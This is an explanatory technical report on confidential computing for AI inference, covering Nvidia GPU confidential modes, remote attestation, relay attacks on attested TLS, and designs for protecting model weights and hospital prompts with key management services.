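When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory before anyone else can use it.

Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University tested how thoroughly the firewall in step 3 closes off an H100 GPU (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). From the host, they read the whole 16-megabyte range of control registers four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. About 333,000 reads returned a value other than zero or an error code in ordinary mode, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode. Nvidia needs some registers to stay open so that a provider can manage the hardware, but it has not published what each of them does. Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain the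 ones it has not documented.

### Moving data and commands to the GPU

An external device normally cannot read a confidential virtual machine's private memory. This matters little for a network card, which only delivers data and can handle it in encrypted form, but a GPU has to compute on unencrypted data.

Nvidia uses a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the hypervisor can all reach. The driver encrypts the prompt in private memory and places the encrypted prompt in the bounce buffer. A copy engine, which moves data for the GPU, fetches it over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices. The copy engine then decrypts the prompt into the GPU's protected memory. The reply returns by the same route.

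The encryption method, AES-GCM, also produces a tag that depends on the key and on every bit of the message. If someone on the host changes the message, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects it. Each side also keeps a message counter and uses it to compute the tag. If a malicious hypervisor records message 17 and resends it after the GPU's counter has reached 18, the tag doesn't match and the GPU rejects the message.

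Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the H100 derive 44 separate keys from their shared secret. Of these, 32 belong to the eight copy engines, each of which has separate keys for the two transfer directions and for two levels of software privilege. The other 12 protect commands, error reports and similar traffic.

Inside the GPU, the computing cores work at full speed on unencrypted data in protected memory. Once a core has used that memory, the hardware stops it from reaching any memory outside it. Only certain engines can send data out, and they encrypt it first. Nvidia's engineers adapted the idea from an older feature for playing copy-protected films, which stopped other parts of the GPU from copying decoded frames out of a reserved area.

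Sources differ on whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes it as encrypted. Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while it works. Nvidia's engineers have also described the H100's memory as unencrypted, reasoning that common probing tools cannot reach it because it sits in the same package as the GPU chip. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not audit security, so a buyer should assume that anyone who gets past the package and the firewall can read the memory.

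Commands need protection too, because someone who could change them might make the GPU run a different program. In ordinary mode, the processor can write many of them directly into the GPU. In confidential mode, the driver encrypts commands for a control processor on the GPU and leaves them in shared memory for it to collect. Gu and colleagues found that some accompanying information, such as message counts and queue positions, is left unencrypted.

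They also reconstructed how the driver starts memory-management tasks, such as moving a page between the CPU's memory and the GPU's. At start-up, the driver sends signed instructions that set up 16 channels in protected memory. Each channel then alternates between decrypting the next set of instructions into protected memory and running them, so the host cannot change the instructions between the check and the run.

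The mode also removes tools that programmers use to make software faster. Performance counters record activity inside the GPU, such as how busy its parts are, and someone who could read them might infer what a customer's program is doing. Confidential mode disables them, along with the chip's debugging port. It also limits the server's remote-management controller to reading basic information on the card's health. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's usual timing function became unreliable and sometimes returned negative times, because the mode restricts fine-grained timers. They used a clock register on the GPU instead, so the restriction does not remove every source of timing information.

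Nvidia provides a developer mode in which the encryption still runs but the counters can be read. The GPU's signed report shows when this mode is on, and a hospital's software should refuse to send records to a GPU in this mode.

### What Nvidia documents and what researchers inferred

Nvidia's publications outline the protected memory, the firewall, the key exchange, the encrypted bounce buffers and the signed report. They give much less detail about which part of the chip does each job and how the parts start one another. Most of the firmware is closed-source, as is the part of the driver that CUDA programs use directly.

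Gu and colleagues worked around this by adding logging code to the parts of the driver whose source Nvidia has published. They also replaced a standard encryption library with a version that recorded each call, and inspected the shared memory from the hypervisor. They then compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents. This gave them direct evidence of which keys exist, which messages the driver encrypts and what remains visible to the host.

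Gu and colleagues are less certain about the GPU's internal parts. According to an Nvidia talk, for example, one security processor on the chip switches on the mode and produces the signed report, but according to the company's patents, another does both. Gu and colleagues lean towards the patents, but say the difference does not matter for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. They had to rely on an Nvidia engineer's post on the company's developer forum for the order in which the parts start up.

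The closed part of the driver handles the prompts and weights, which leaves a more important gap. Gu and colleagues could see this code fetch the copy engines' keys and call the encryption library, but they could not follow the data from start to finish. They therefore recorded the security of this path as unknown and labelled their description of it as speculation.

Asad and Grunseid later moved 8.25 gibibytes of data from a B200 GPU to the virtual machine while monitoring the decryption function in the same library. The function processed 8.44 gibibytes in 17,505 calls, slightly more than they had moved. This suggests that the driver encrypts bulk data as Nvidia describes, but does not rule out that some smaller item travels unprotected.

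### An ordinary GPU attached to a protected processor

A provider could also attach a GPU without a confidential mode, or with the mode switched off, to a confidential virtual machine. The processor would still protect the virtual machine's private memory. But the GPU cannot read that memory, so the driver would have to put the prompt and the weights in shared memory unencrypted. The hypervisor could copy them there, and someone with a probe could copy them from the PCIe connection. Researchers had already reconstructed neural networks by observing this kind of traffic before encrypted connections were available.

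The data would be no safer after reaching the GPU. Gu and colleagues explain that in ordinary mode, the host's administrators can read and change the GPU's memory and control registers. They could therefore take the weights, the key-value cache and the reply, or alter the calculation. The TEE would protect only the preparation of the text before the GPU gets it and the handling of the reply afterwards.

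The hospital could easily miss this, because the processor's signed report would still be valid. That report covers the virtual machine but not the GPU, so the hospital's software also needs to check a report from the GPU.

Researchers have tried to protect GPUs that lack a confidential mode. The SAGE system used an SGX enclave to check the software on a GPU, and Honeycomb analysed GPU programs before allowing them to run. An earlier proposal, Graviton, needed changes to the GPU, and its designers could test those changes only in emulation. Nvidia could build the protection into the chip and its firmware, which outside researchers generally cannot do.

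### From one GPU to a rack

The amount of hardware one boundary can cover determines which models can run inside it. The type of H100 that Gu and colleagues tested has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fits but leaves little room for the key-value cache. Larger models have to be split across several GPUs, which use NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, to exchange intermediate results derived from the prompt.

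On Hopper, Protected PCIe mode lets one confidential virtual machine use eight GPUs in a host. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that it works only on one air-cooled server design, and only if the virtual machine takes all eight. The mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but Nvidia left traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. Someone who could tap the NVLink connections, or the switches that join them, could read or alter the intermediate results.

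Blackwell GPUs have encryption circuits for NVLink, so one virtual machine can use up to eight of them with every connection encrypted. Software support came after the hardware. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, one user could not get NVLink to appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs. Nvidia replied that a later release would add support, and a user afterwards confirmed that eight B200s worked with a newer driver. By June 2026 Asad and Grunseid were running models on such a system, but the switches still could not send a single copy of a message to several GPUs at once, so some programs had to use a slower method.

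Each B200 has a measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight have about 1,460. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs about 1,000 gigabytes, so it fits on eight B200s with room for the key-value cache. A model with three trillion weights would not fit even at half a byte per weight, because it would need about 1,500 gigabytes.

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, is meant to extend the boundary to a whole rack. Nvidia describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 Vera processors and the connections between them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that Nvidia launched the platform in January 2026, with partners due to start offering it in the second half of the year. In July, *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) reported on a rack running OpenAI workloads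 in an Nvidia laboratory. The claim that the protection covers the whole rack comes from Nvidia, whereas outside researchers have examined Hopper and measured Blackwell. A model owner planning to rely on that protection should ask for a technical description and a test with the confidential mode switched on.

Nvidia also offers the protection without virtual machines. On 21 October 2026 it introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of the most advanced models run them on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, as Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports. According to Nvidia, the model owner operates and checks the environment, and the company that owns the servers stays outside the trust boundary. This suits a developer worried about theft of its weights, but it does less for a hospital that also distrusts the developer, since the developer controls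 all the software on the machine.

### Several hosts and the TDISP standard

Large services often spread their work over several hosts. In one common design, one group of GPUs reads prompts and another generates replies, so the key-value cache has to be sent across the network. GPUDirect RDMA normally lets a network card copy data directly to and from GPU memory, but Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia's confidential mode blocks it.

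The GPU's firewall keeps untrusted devices, including network cards, out of protected memory. The GPU could send out encrypted data, but only the driver in its own virtual machine has the key. So the first GPU has to encrypt the key-value cache for its virtual machine, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the network. The second virtual machine decrypts it and encrypts it for the second GPU. The cache goes through three rounds of encryption and decryption instead of moving directly between the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how this affects the performance of a working service.

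Several hosts can work together, but each remains a separate protected area. The software has to check every host and encrypt the traffic between hosts.

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) standard would let a confidential virtual machine admit a device to its protected area. A trusted component on the processor first collects proof of the device's identity and firmware and passes it to the virtual machine. The processor and the device also set up hardware encryption on the PCIe connection. If the virtual machine accepts the device, the device can read and write private memory directly, and the processor checks that each request comes from that device. Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

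With TDISP, a GPU would no longer need bounce buffers, and the driver would no longer have to encrypt each item in software. That would save time and remove the risk that a programmer forgets to protect something. If the network card also supported TDISP, direct transfers between the card and the GPU could resume inside the boundary.

The change also adds a security risk. At present, a malicious or faulty GPU can reach only the pages that the virtual machine has shared. Under TDISP, the virtual machine would let the GPU, and perhaps the network card, access its private memory, so a flaw in either device's firmware could do more damage.

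The processor, the device and any PCIe switch between them must all support the new method. Blackwell GPUs have the necessary hardware, but Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's version 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for the link encryption and device checks in February 2026. In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that full hardware and driver support for their system was not yet shipping. A buyer should therefore ask whether TDISP works on the exact processor, GPU and driver combination on offer.

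### Other accelerators

Some AI chips other than Nvidia's GPUs also have this kind of protection. Schambach and colleagues list the IPU, an AI processor from the British company Graphcore, and researchers have designed TEEs for neural processing units. For any other chip, specific features matter more than the label "confidential". The chip should have its own identity key, produce a signed report, block the host from its memory, and encrypt its traffic with both the processor and other chips of the same kind.

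A model owner who uses several types of chip has to apply this test to all of them. elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that the weights are only as secure as the least secure chip and data centre that hold a copy. A thief who gets the weights from an unprotected accelerator does not need to attack the protected ones.

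## Checking remotely what is running

The hospital cannot inspect the processor or the GPU that will handle its records, so it relies on remote attestation. Even when the signature on the attestation report is valid, the hospital still has to know which measurement a trustworthy program would have and that the report comes from the machine it is connected to.

### From the challenge to the decision

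Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina describe in *TLS and TEEs* how their confidential computing system, Cocos AI, handles the exchange. With the hospital as the client, the exchange has five steps.

1. The hospital's software generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and sends it to the server. In Cocos AI the nonce is 64 bytes long.
2. The program in the confidential virtual machine creates a new pair of keys for this connection. It hashes the public key together with the nonce and passes the hash to the processor.
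3. The processor puts the hash in a report, together with its firmware version, its security settings and the measurement it took when the virtual machine started. It then signs the report.
4. The server sends the hospital the report, the public key and the certificates needed to check the signature.
5. The hospital's software checks the signature, recalculates the hash and compares the other fields with its own policy. It sends records only if everything matches.

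A chain of certificates makes the signature convincing. On an AMD server, the chip signs the report with its own key. AMD certifies that key with an intermediate key, and certifies the intermediate key with its root key. The hospital's software needs only the root public key in advance. It should also check AMD's list of withdrawn certificates.

The nonce prevents a provider from reusing an old report. Without it, a provider could save a valid report on Monday, load a different program on Tuesday and send Monday's report to every new customer. A report that contains the hospital's nonce must have been created after the nonce was.

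The hospital can run these checks itself, as Cocos AI's client does, or use a separate verification service. Using a service saves work because evidence formats differ between chip makers. *TrustMee* (2026), for example, describes separate verification components for AMD's and Intel's evidence. But the service learns which server the hospital is contacting and when. Alternatively, the server can get a signed verdict from the service and show it to its customers. In both cases, the hospital has to trust whoever runs the service, so a verifier run by the provider adds little assurance.

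### One report to accept and three to refuse

The table shows a simplified policy and four reports. Real hashes are much longer. All four come from genuine chips and have valid signatures.

| Field | Hospital's policy | Report A | Report B | Report C | Report D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Chain ends at the chip maker's root key | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Hash of nonce and public key | b81e | b81e | b81e | b81e | b81e |
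| Firmware version | 24 or later | 24 | 24 | 21 | 24 |
| Debug mode | Off | Off | On | Off | Off |
| Measurement | 9f2a | 9f2a | 9f2a | 9f2a | e603 |
| Decision | | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Report B has the right measurement, so the server loaded the approved program. But debug mode lets the hypervisor read the virtual machine's memory, which defeats the purpose of the TEE. Developers use this mode to find faults, and it is easy to leave on by accident.

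In report C, the chip's firmware lacks the latest security fixes. AMD's firmware derives the signing key from secrets unique to the chip and from the version number, so old firmware does not have the key for version 24 and can't sign a report as that version.

Report D contains an unknown measurement. The provider may have installed a harmless update, or a program that copies every prompt. The hospital can't tell which, because a hash doesn't show how a program behaves. It should refuse until it has examined the new version. It should also remove old measurements from its policy when someone finds a flaw in the programs they identify. Otherwise the provider could go back to a vulnerable version and still pass.

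### Checking the processor and the GPU together

An Nvidia GPU signs its own report with a key whose certificate chain ends at Nvidia. The report contains a nonce and measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each version and confirms that confidential mode is on and developer mode is off.

The hospital can ask for both reports and check them itself. It can also check only the processor's report and let the program in the virtual machine check the GPU's, which the program has to do anyway before sending the GPU any data. This is safe if the hospital has confirmed that the program stops when the GPU fails the check. The processor's report then shows that the server loaded that program, including the code that checks the GPU.

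Two valid reports do not prove that the two chips are working together. A dishonest provider could attach an unprotected GPU and forward a report from a genuine one in another rack. The virtual machine must therefore set up its encrypted channel with the GPU whose identity it has checked. The unprotected GPU lacks the genuine GPU's private key, so it can't complete the key exchange. On a server with eight GPUs, the program must repeat the procedure for each one.

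### Learning which measurement to expect

The policy above accepts measurement 9f2a. If the hospital has only the model owner's word for that value, a matching report proves only that the server runs whatever the owner built, so attestation protects the hospital from the provider but not from the model owner. Suppose the owner publishes clean source code, but its build computer adds a few lines that save each prompt. The owner then announces the altered program's measurement, 9f2a, and every report passes.

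If the hospital built the program, the model owner would have no reason to trust the measurement either, because the hospital could add code that copies the decrypted weights. The two banks that want to train a joint fraud detector have the same problem. When one party controls the build, the others have only that party's word for what is in it, so each party must be able to connect the measurement to code it has examined.

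Publishing the source code is the first step, but it is not enough. Compilers and packaging tools often insert the date, folder names or the latest version of some library. Two engineers who build the same source on different days can therefore get programs with different hashes, and neither can tell from the hashes whether the difference is harmless.

A reproducible build removes these variations. The developers fix the version of every tool and library, set a constant date and pack the files in a fixed order. Anyone who follows the instructions then gets an identical program, bit for bit. The hospital, or an auditor it trusts, builds the program from the published source and calculates the measurement. If the result is 41d0 when the owner announced 9f2a, the owner's program does not match the published source. The calculation must include everything the processor measures at launch. On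 AMD's processors, this includes the virtual machine's firmware and some of its settings, such as the number of virtual processors.

Reproducible builds reveal code that someone added during the build, but not a weakness written into the source or a malicious compiler that both the publisher and the verifier use.

Companies that won't publish their source code can show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor can then build the program and sign a statement of its measurement, but the hospital has to trust the auditor. Researchers can also analyse the compiled program, which is slower because the compiler has removed most of the names and comments that make source code readable. They can find a suspicious network connection this way, but they can seldom rule out a well-hidden one.

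Frequent updates are another difficulty because few hospitals can review a new version every week. A public transparency log helps. The developer adds each release's measurement to a list that it can extend but not secretly edit, and the hospital's software accepts only measurements on the list.

The log operator condenses the list into one hash, called the root. For a log with four entries, A to D, the operator hashes each entry, hashes the results for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two results together to get the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The hospital can use these with C to calculate the root and compare it with the published one. A log with about a million entries needs only 20 hashes per proof. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had saved an earlier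 root could detect the change.

A dishonest operator could still show the hospital a separate log with its own root, so users and independent observers need to compare the roots they receive. If they do, a developer can't give one customer a special version without leaving a public trace. Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute. It publishes the software images for researchers to inspect, and a user's device sends requests only to servers whose measurements are in the log. A log doesn't stop a developer from releasing a harmful program, so someone still has to examine the entries.

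### Tying the report to the connection

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts most web traffic, including the hospital's requests. In the current version, TLS 1.3, a connection opens with a handshake. The client and the server each send a fresh public value, called a key share, and use these values to derive a shared secret by the Diffie–Hellman method. The server then sends a certificate containing its name and a public key, and signs the messages exchanged so far with the matching private key. Both sides then derive the keys that encrypt the actual data.

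If an attestation report contained only the hospital's nonce, an attacker on the network could answer the hospital's connection, forward the nonce to a genuine TEE and pass back the genuine report. The hospital would accept the report and send its records to the attacker. In this relay attack, the report is accurate but describes a different machine from the one that receives the data.

Attested TLS protocols combine the report with the handshake. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) introduced an early version, RA-TLS, for Intel's SGX. In RA-TLS, the server's certificate contains the evidence that links the report to the connection, so developers do not have to change their TLS software.

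In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found a weakness in Intel's RA-TLS and in a later proposal called TLS-a. Both replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, so the client checks what software the server runs but no longer checks whose server it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. This does little harm while every TEE is sound, but an attacker who has broken into one TEE anywhere, perhaps on a machine at home, can divert other people's connections to it. A client can prevent this by checking an ordinary certificate as well as the attestation evidence.

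### Seven binding methods and their failure

A second study led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden asked whether attested TLS is safe once someone has fixed the diversion problem. The paper, *Intra-handshake.fail*, passed peer review for ESORICS 2026, a European computer security conference. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, list seven values that a server could place in its report to tie it to the connection:

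- the random number that every TLS client sends
- a separate nonce for attestation
- an "early exporter", calculated from the client's opening message
- the server's public key for the connection
- the attestation nonce and the early exporter
- the attestation nonce and the server's public key
- the attestation nonce, the server's public key and the early exporter

They modelled all seven in ProVerif, a program that searches for ways an attacker could intercept, alter and combine messages, and found that all of them allowed relay attacks. Their model started from the version with diversion fixed, so the result applies only to relay attacks.

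The difficulty of the attack depends on what the report contains. If it contains only the client's random number, the attacker only has to forward that number to a genuine TEE. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, which should never leave the TEE. An attacker who has stolen that key can obtain a genuine report, send the hospital a different key share and sign the handshake with the stolen key. The hospital and the attacker then derive the same encryption keys.

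Sardar and his co-authors measure the link between the report and the connection at three levels. At the weakest level, the report is tied to the same Diffie–Hellman secret that the client holds. At the second, it is tied to the key that encrypts the rest of the handshake, and at the strongest, to the key that encrypts the data. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar (2026) reported that none of the methods reached even the weakest level.

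The strongest level is hard to reach because the server sends its report inside the certificate message, before the data key can be computed. That key depends on every handshake message up to the server's last one. Sardar and his co-authors propose changing the handshake signature to reach the second level, and recommend sending the report after the handshake to reach the strongest.

### Affected systems and the dispute over a standard

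The sixth method was the most popular, used by Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a test implementation from the Confidential Computing Consortium. Meta's private AI processing used the first method, and its updated specification uses the sixth, according to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026). The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the attack, but had not used formal methods such as ProVerif.

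The flaw in Cocos AI has the public identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. It affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel processors. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* states that the attacker must first extract the temporary private key, through physical access, a side channel or a related flaw in the processor. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026.

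That condition affects how serious the danger is. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but point out that Cocos AI makes a new key for every connection, so an attacker who steals one has little time to use it. But an attacker may be able to guess a key without entering the TEE. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues cite a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return poor random numbers while signalling success. They do not show that anyone has broken an attested TLS system this way.

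They also compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for several hardware attacks, and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because some physical attacks on TEEs have no score, and chip makers generally treat such attacks as out of scope for their products. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, places the fault in the link between the attestation and the connection, not in the hardware's root of trust. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a competing design, but the database entry supports that reading.

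The researchers first told a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI's developers acknowledged the problem publicly in February 2026 and planned to adopt the proposed handshake change. In July the Consortium's test implementation was archived and the drafters of one affected protocol withdrew it. Edgeless Systems published advisories in July and August. Privasys, another vendor, archived its version in September and switched to post-handshake attestation. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable that month.

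The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, has a working group on the problem. The group's charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a standard way to bind attestation to TLS 1.3, along with formal analysis. By late September the group had adopted only a document on use cases and was still discussing competing protocol proposals.

*Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026) proposes keeping the report inside the handshake and tying it to the server's public key and a hash of the opening messages, which include both sides' fresh key shares. Its drafters argue that this hash is unique to each connection and therefore resists relay just as well as a value taken after the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reply that the hash contains no shared secret, so someone outside the exchange can calculate it.

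The disagreement is about whether an attacker can get a genuine TEE to sign a hash from someone else's connection. The draft requires the TEE to check the hash against the key it holds. But according to the draft, some TEEs sign any value that software gives them without checking it. On such hardware, protection depends on whether the measured software inside the TEE checks the hash and keeps its key secret.

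Two other designs change what the report is tied to. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties it to the server's key share, and attests only a share that belongs to a live connection in that virtual machine. If a relay substituted its own share, that share would not match the report. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds proof of which organisation a machine belongs to, so an attacker can't divert a connection to a machine in their own home. The hospital then has to trust that organisation to guard its buildings.

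For a service bought now, attestation after the handshake is the safer choice. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for it. The connection opens before the check finishes, so the hospital's software must hold back all records and any decryption keys until the attestation report has passed. The software should also check the server's ordinary certificate.

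### What a valid report establishes

If a report is fresh, meets the hospital's policy and belongs to the hospital's connection, it shows that a genuine chip, with the stated firmware and debugging off, started a virtual machine with exactly the measured software. It also shows that this virtual machine holds the key used for the connection. Both conclusions assume that nobody has stolen the chip's signing key, and attackers have stolen such keys from some TEEs.

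The attestation report does not show that the software is free of flaws. In November 2026, an intruder exploited a TEE-based provider's model-serving program. The provider could have passed attestation while running that program, because a flawed program has a stable measurement like any other.

An attestation report can include a chip's identity number, but it also does not show where the machine is. A hospital that must keep its records in one country needs separate evidence of location, such as a register of which chips are in which data centre.

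The measurement also describes the software at launch, and much can change afterwards. Model weights are often too large to include in the launch image, so the program loads them later, and it may load settings later too. If a settings file can turn on request logging, a provider could run the approved program, pass attestation and save every prompt.

Developers can cover later files with a running measurement, which the hardware keeps in a special register. Before loading a file, the program hashes it, and the hardware replaces the register's value with a new one:

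new value = hash(old value, hash of the file)

If the program loads the settings and then the weights, the final value depends on both files and on their order. The hospital knows which files to expect, so it can calculate the expected value and compare it with the one in the report. Software can't remove an entry, because it can only add more hashes.

The register records only what the program measures. If an attacker uses a programming error to change code already in memory, no new file is loaded and the value stays the same, so a fresh report would not reveal the change. A fresh report would reveal newly measured files and updated firmware, so a client that keeps a connection open for days should repeat the check. TLS has no standard way for a server to send a new report within an existing connection. One option in the IETF draft is to open a new connection with a new report before closing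 the old one.

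## Building a private inference service

Attestation lets the hospital refuse a server it can't trust, but someone still has to build a secure one, load the weights into it and stop the records from leaking on the way in or out. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design that builders can adapt to different hardware. It covers how to protect both the model owner's weights and the hospital's prompts.

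### From encrypted weights to an encrypted answer

The model owner first encrypts the weights, usually with two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key encrypts the data key. The second key stays in a key management service (KMS), which holds keys and uses them only under set conditions. With this method, called envelope encryption, the KMS processes only a short key instead of a terabyte of weights. The owner can then keep the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage. A thief who copies them can't use them without the data key, but may keep them in the hope of getting it later. AES-GCM can safely encrypt only about 64 gigabytes as a single message, so the owner has to split larger models into pieces and encrypt each one separately.

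Next, someone builds the loader, the program that will run in the TEE. It fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them, loads them onto the GPU and answers prompts. It should contain no secrets, because its image is not encrypted and anyone with a copy could extract them. It should also work with many models, so that the owner can introduce a new one without changing the loader's measurement and the hospital doesn't have to review new code. However, the measurement then doesn't show which model is running, so a hospital that has approved a particular model for clinical use should also check a hash of the weights.

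The provider's software on the host starts the loader in a TEE and checks its attestation report, so nobody can substitute another program at launch. In the reference design, the TEE has no network connection of its own. It reaches storage, the KMS and the hospital through a narrow channel to the host, which forwards encrypted traffic it can't read.

The loader then has to obtain the data key:

1. It creates a temporary key pair and gets an attestation report that contains the public key.
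2. It opens a TLS connection to the KMS and sends the report along with the encrypted data key.
3. The KMS checks the report's signature and compares the measurement with its policy.
4. If both are right, the KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The loader recovers the data key with its private key, which never leaves the TEE, and decrypts the weights.

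Step 4 ties the reply to the program that passed the check. Anyone else who intercepts it gets a key they can't decrypt.

The service can now take prompts. The hospital's software itself checks the loader's attestation report, then encrypts the prompt with a public key from the report so that only the loader can decrypt it. Alternatively, the hospital can encrypt its records with a key in its own KMS, under a policy that allows only the approved loader to decrypt them. This method suits large batches because the encrypted records can stay in storage until a TEE is ready. In both cases, the loader encrypts the answer before it leaves the TEE.

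All this assumes that the loader does nothing with the weights and prompts beyond what inference requires. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the loader's source code. If the model owner and the provider own the code jointly, the owner can check that it doesn't leak weights and the provider can check that it doesn't leak prompts, but the hospital has to trust the provider. If they publish the code, the hospital can check too.

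### Where to keep the key to the weights

Anyone who can make the KMS release the data key can read the weights, however secure the TEE is. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS.

| Place for the KMS | Main advantage | Who might still get the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's cloud, in the model owner's account | Ready-made, sometimes with built-in support for attestation rules | The provider, or anyone who takes over an administrator's account | Keeping control of who can edit the key policy |
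| The model owner's own machine | The provider can't change the policy | Anyone who breaks into that machine | Building a secure KMS that checks attestation correctly, and protecting its connection to the TEE |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected area | Anyone who breaks the TEE or its software | Building the KMS, and preserving the key when the TEE restarts |

The provider's cloud is the most convenient place to keep the decryption key and the easiest to attack. Suppose the model owner keeps everything on Amazon's cloud, and an attacker takes over one of the owner's administrator accounts. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which KMS key protects them. The policy on that key allows only the approved TEE to decrypt, but the administrator has permission to edit the policy. The attacker adds a rule that grants their own account access,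 then uses the KMS to decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. The TEE's attestation reports stay valid because the attacker never tampers with the TEE.

An owner who chooses the cloud KMS anyway can make this attack harder by requiring two people to approve any policy change. The owner should also log every decryption and immediately investigate any request made when no server is starting up. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server has to load the weights.

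A KMS on the owner's own machine removes the provider's control over the policy, but the owner must then write its own attestation check. A mistake in that check can give an attacker the key. For example, if the check accepts a badly formed signature, an attacker can present a malicious loader.

A KMS inside a TEE can lose its key whenever the machine stops, because some confidential virtual machines have no private storage that survives a restart. A builder can avoid this by keeping one TEE running permanently and holding the key in its encrypted memory, but this makes the system more complicated. The RAND study on securing weights in effect requires a KMS inside the TEE for models at its two highest security levels.

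For an ordinary commercial model, the cloud KMS with strict control over policy changes is reasonable if the owner trusts the cloud company and mainly fears outside intruders. An owner that wants protection from the cloud company has to run its own KMS.

Key release gets harder when several programs share one confidential virtual machine, as they often do under Kubernetes. The processor measures the virtual machine at launch, before anyone knows which programs will run there. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that two different programs on the same machine therefore have the same attestation. A KMS that checked only the launch measurement would give either program the other's key. Confidential AI, which sells a protected version of Kubernetes, releases a key only to a program with the approved image and start-up options. Schambach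 and colleagues solve the same problem with a module in the virtual machine's operating system that hashes each application as it runs. Their key service checks the virtual machine and its GPUs before it checks the application's hash.

### Hiding prompts without hiding weights, and the reverse

A service can protect the weights and still expose every prompt. If a model owner follows the steps above for its weights but the network encryption ends outside the TEE, the provider can't copy the model but can read every patient record in the prompts. The provider could still truthfully advertise that the model runs in a TEE.

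If anyone can download a model, the provider has no reason to encrypt its weights, so the service needs no weight key or KMS for it. The service can still run the model in an attested TEE and have the hospital encrypt its prompts all the way to the loader. This protects the hospital's records as well as it would with a secret model.

Sometimes only the weights need to be hidden, because the data owner runs the machines. A company that has spent millions on a specialised model may want to license it to a hospital that will process records only on its own servers. Confidential AI describes how the seller can hand over the encrypted weights and keep control of the policy for releasing the decryption key. The hospital's servers receive the key only if they run the agreed program in a TEE, so the hospital can use the model but not copy it.

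A hospital comparing services should therefore ask where the encryption of its prompts ends, not only whether the service uses confidential computing.

### Mistakes that builders introduce

A builder can do little about risks that come with the hardware except install fixes promptly, but tests can find many of the risks that come from how the service is put together.

| Mistake | What an attacker can do | How to find it |
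|---|---|---|
| The KMS accepts a loader in debug mode | Watch the loader from the host and copy the decrypted weights | Start a test copy in debug mode and ask for a key; the KMS should refuse |
| Network rules allow more destinations than the service needs | Send stolen data out after taking over the loader | Compare the permitted addresses with those in use, then try a forbidden one from a test copy |
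| A retired loader still has access to the key | Start the old version and exploit its known flaw | Compare the measurements in the key policy with the versions in service |
| Logs, caches or crash files leave the TEE unencrypted | Read prompts without entering the TEE | Send prompts that contain a unique phrase and search every log and disk for it |
| The image contains software that the service doesn't use | Exploit a flaw in any of it | List every package and open port in the image, and ask what each is for |

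Network rules tend to become outdated. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, one form of TEE, a settings file lists the services that the protected program may contact. A developer may add an address for one version and forget to remove it when the next version no longer uses it. Nobody notices the mistake because the leftover address doesn't break anything.

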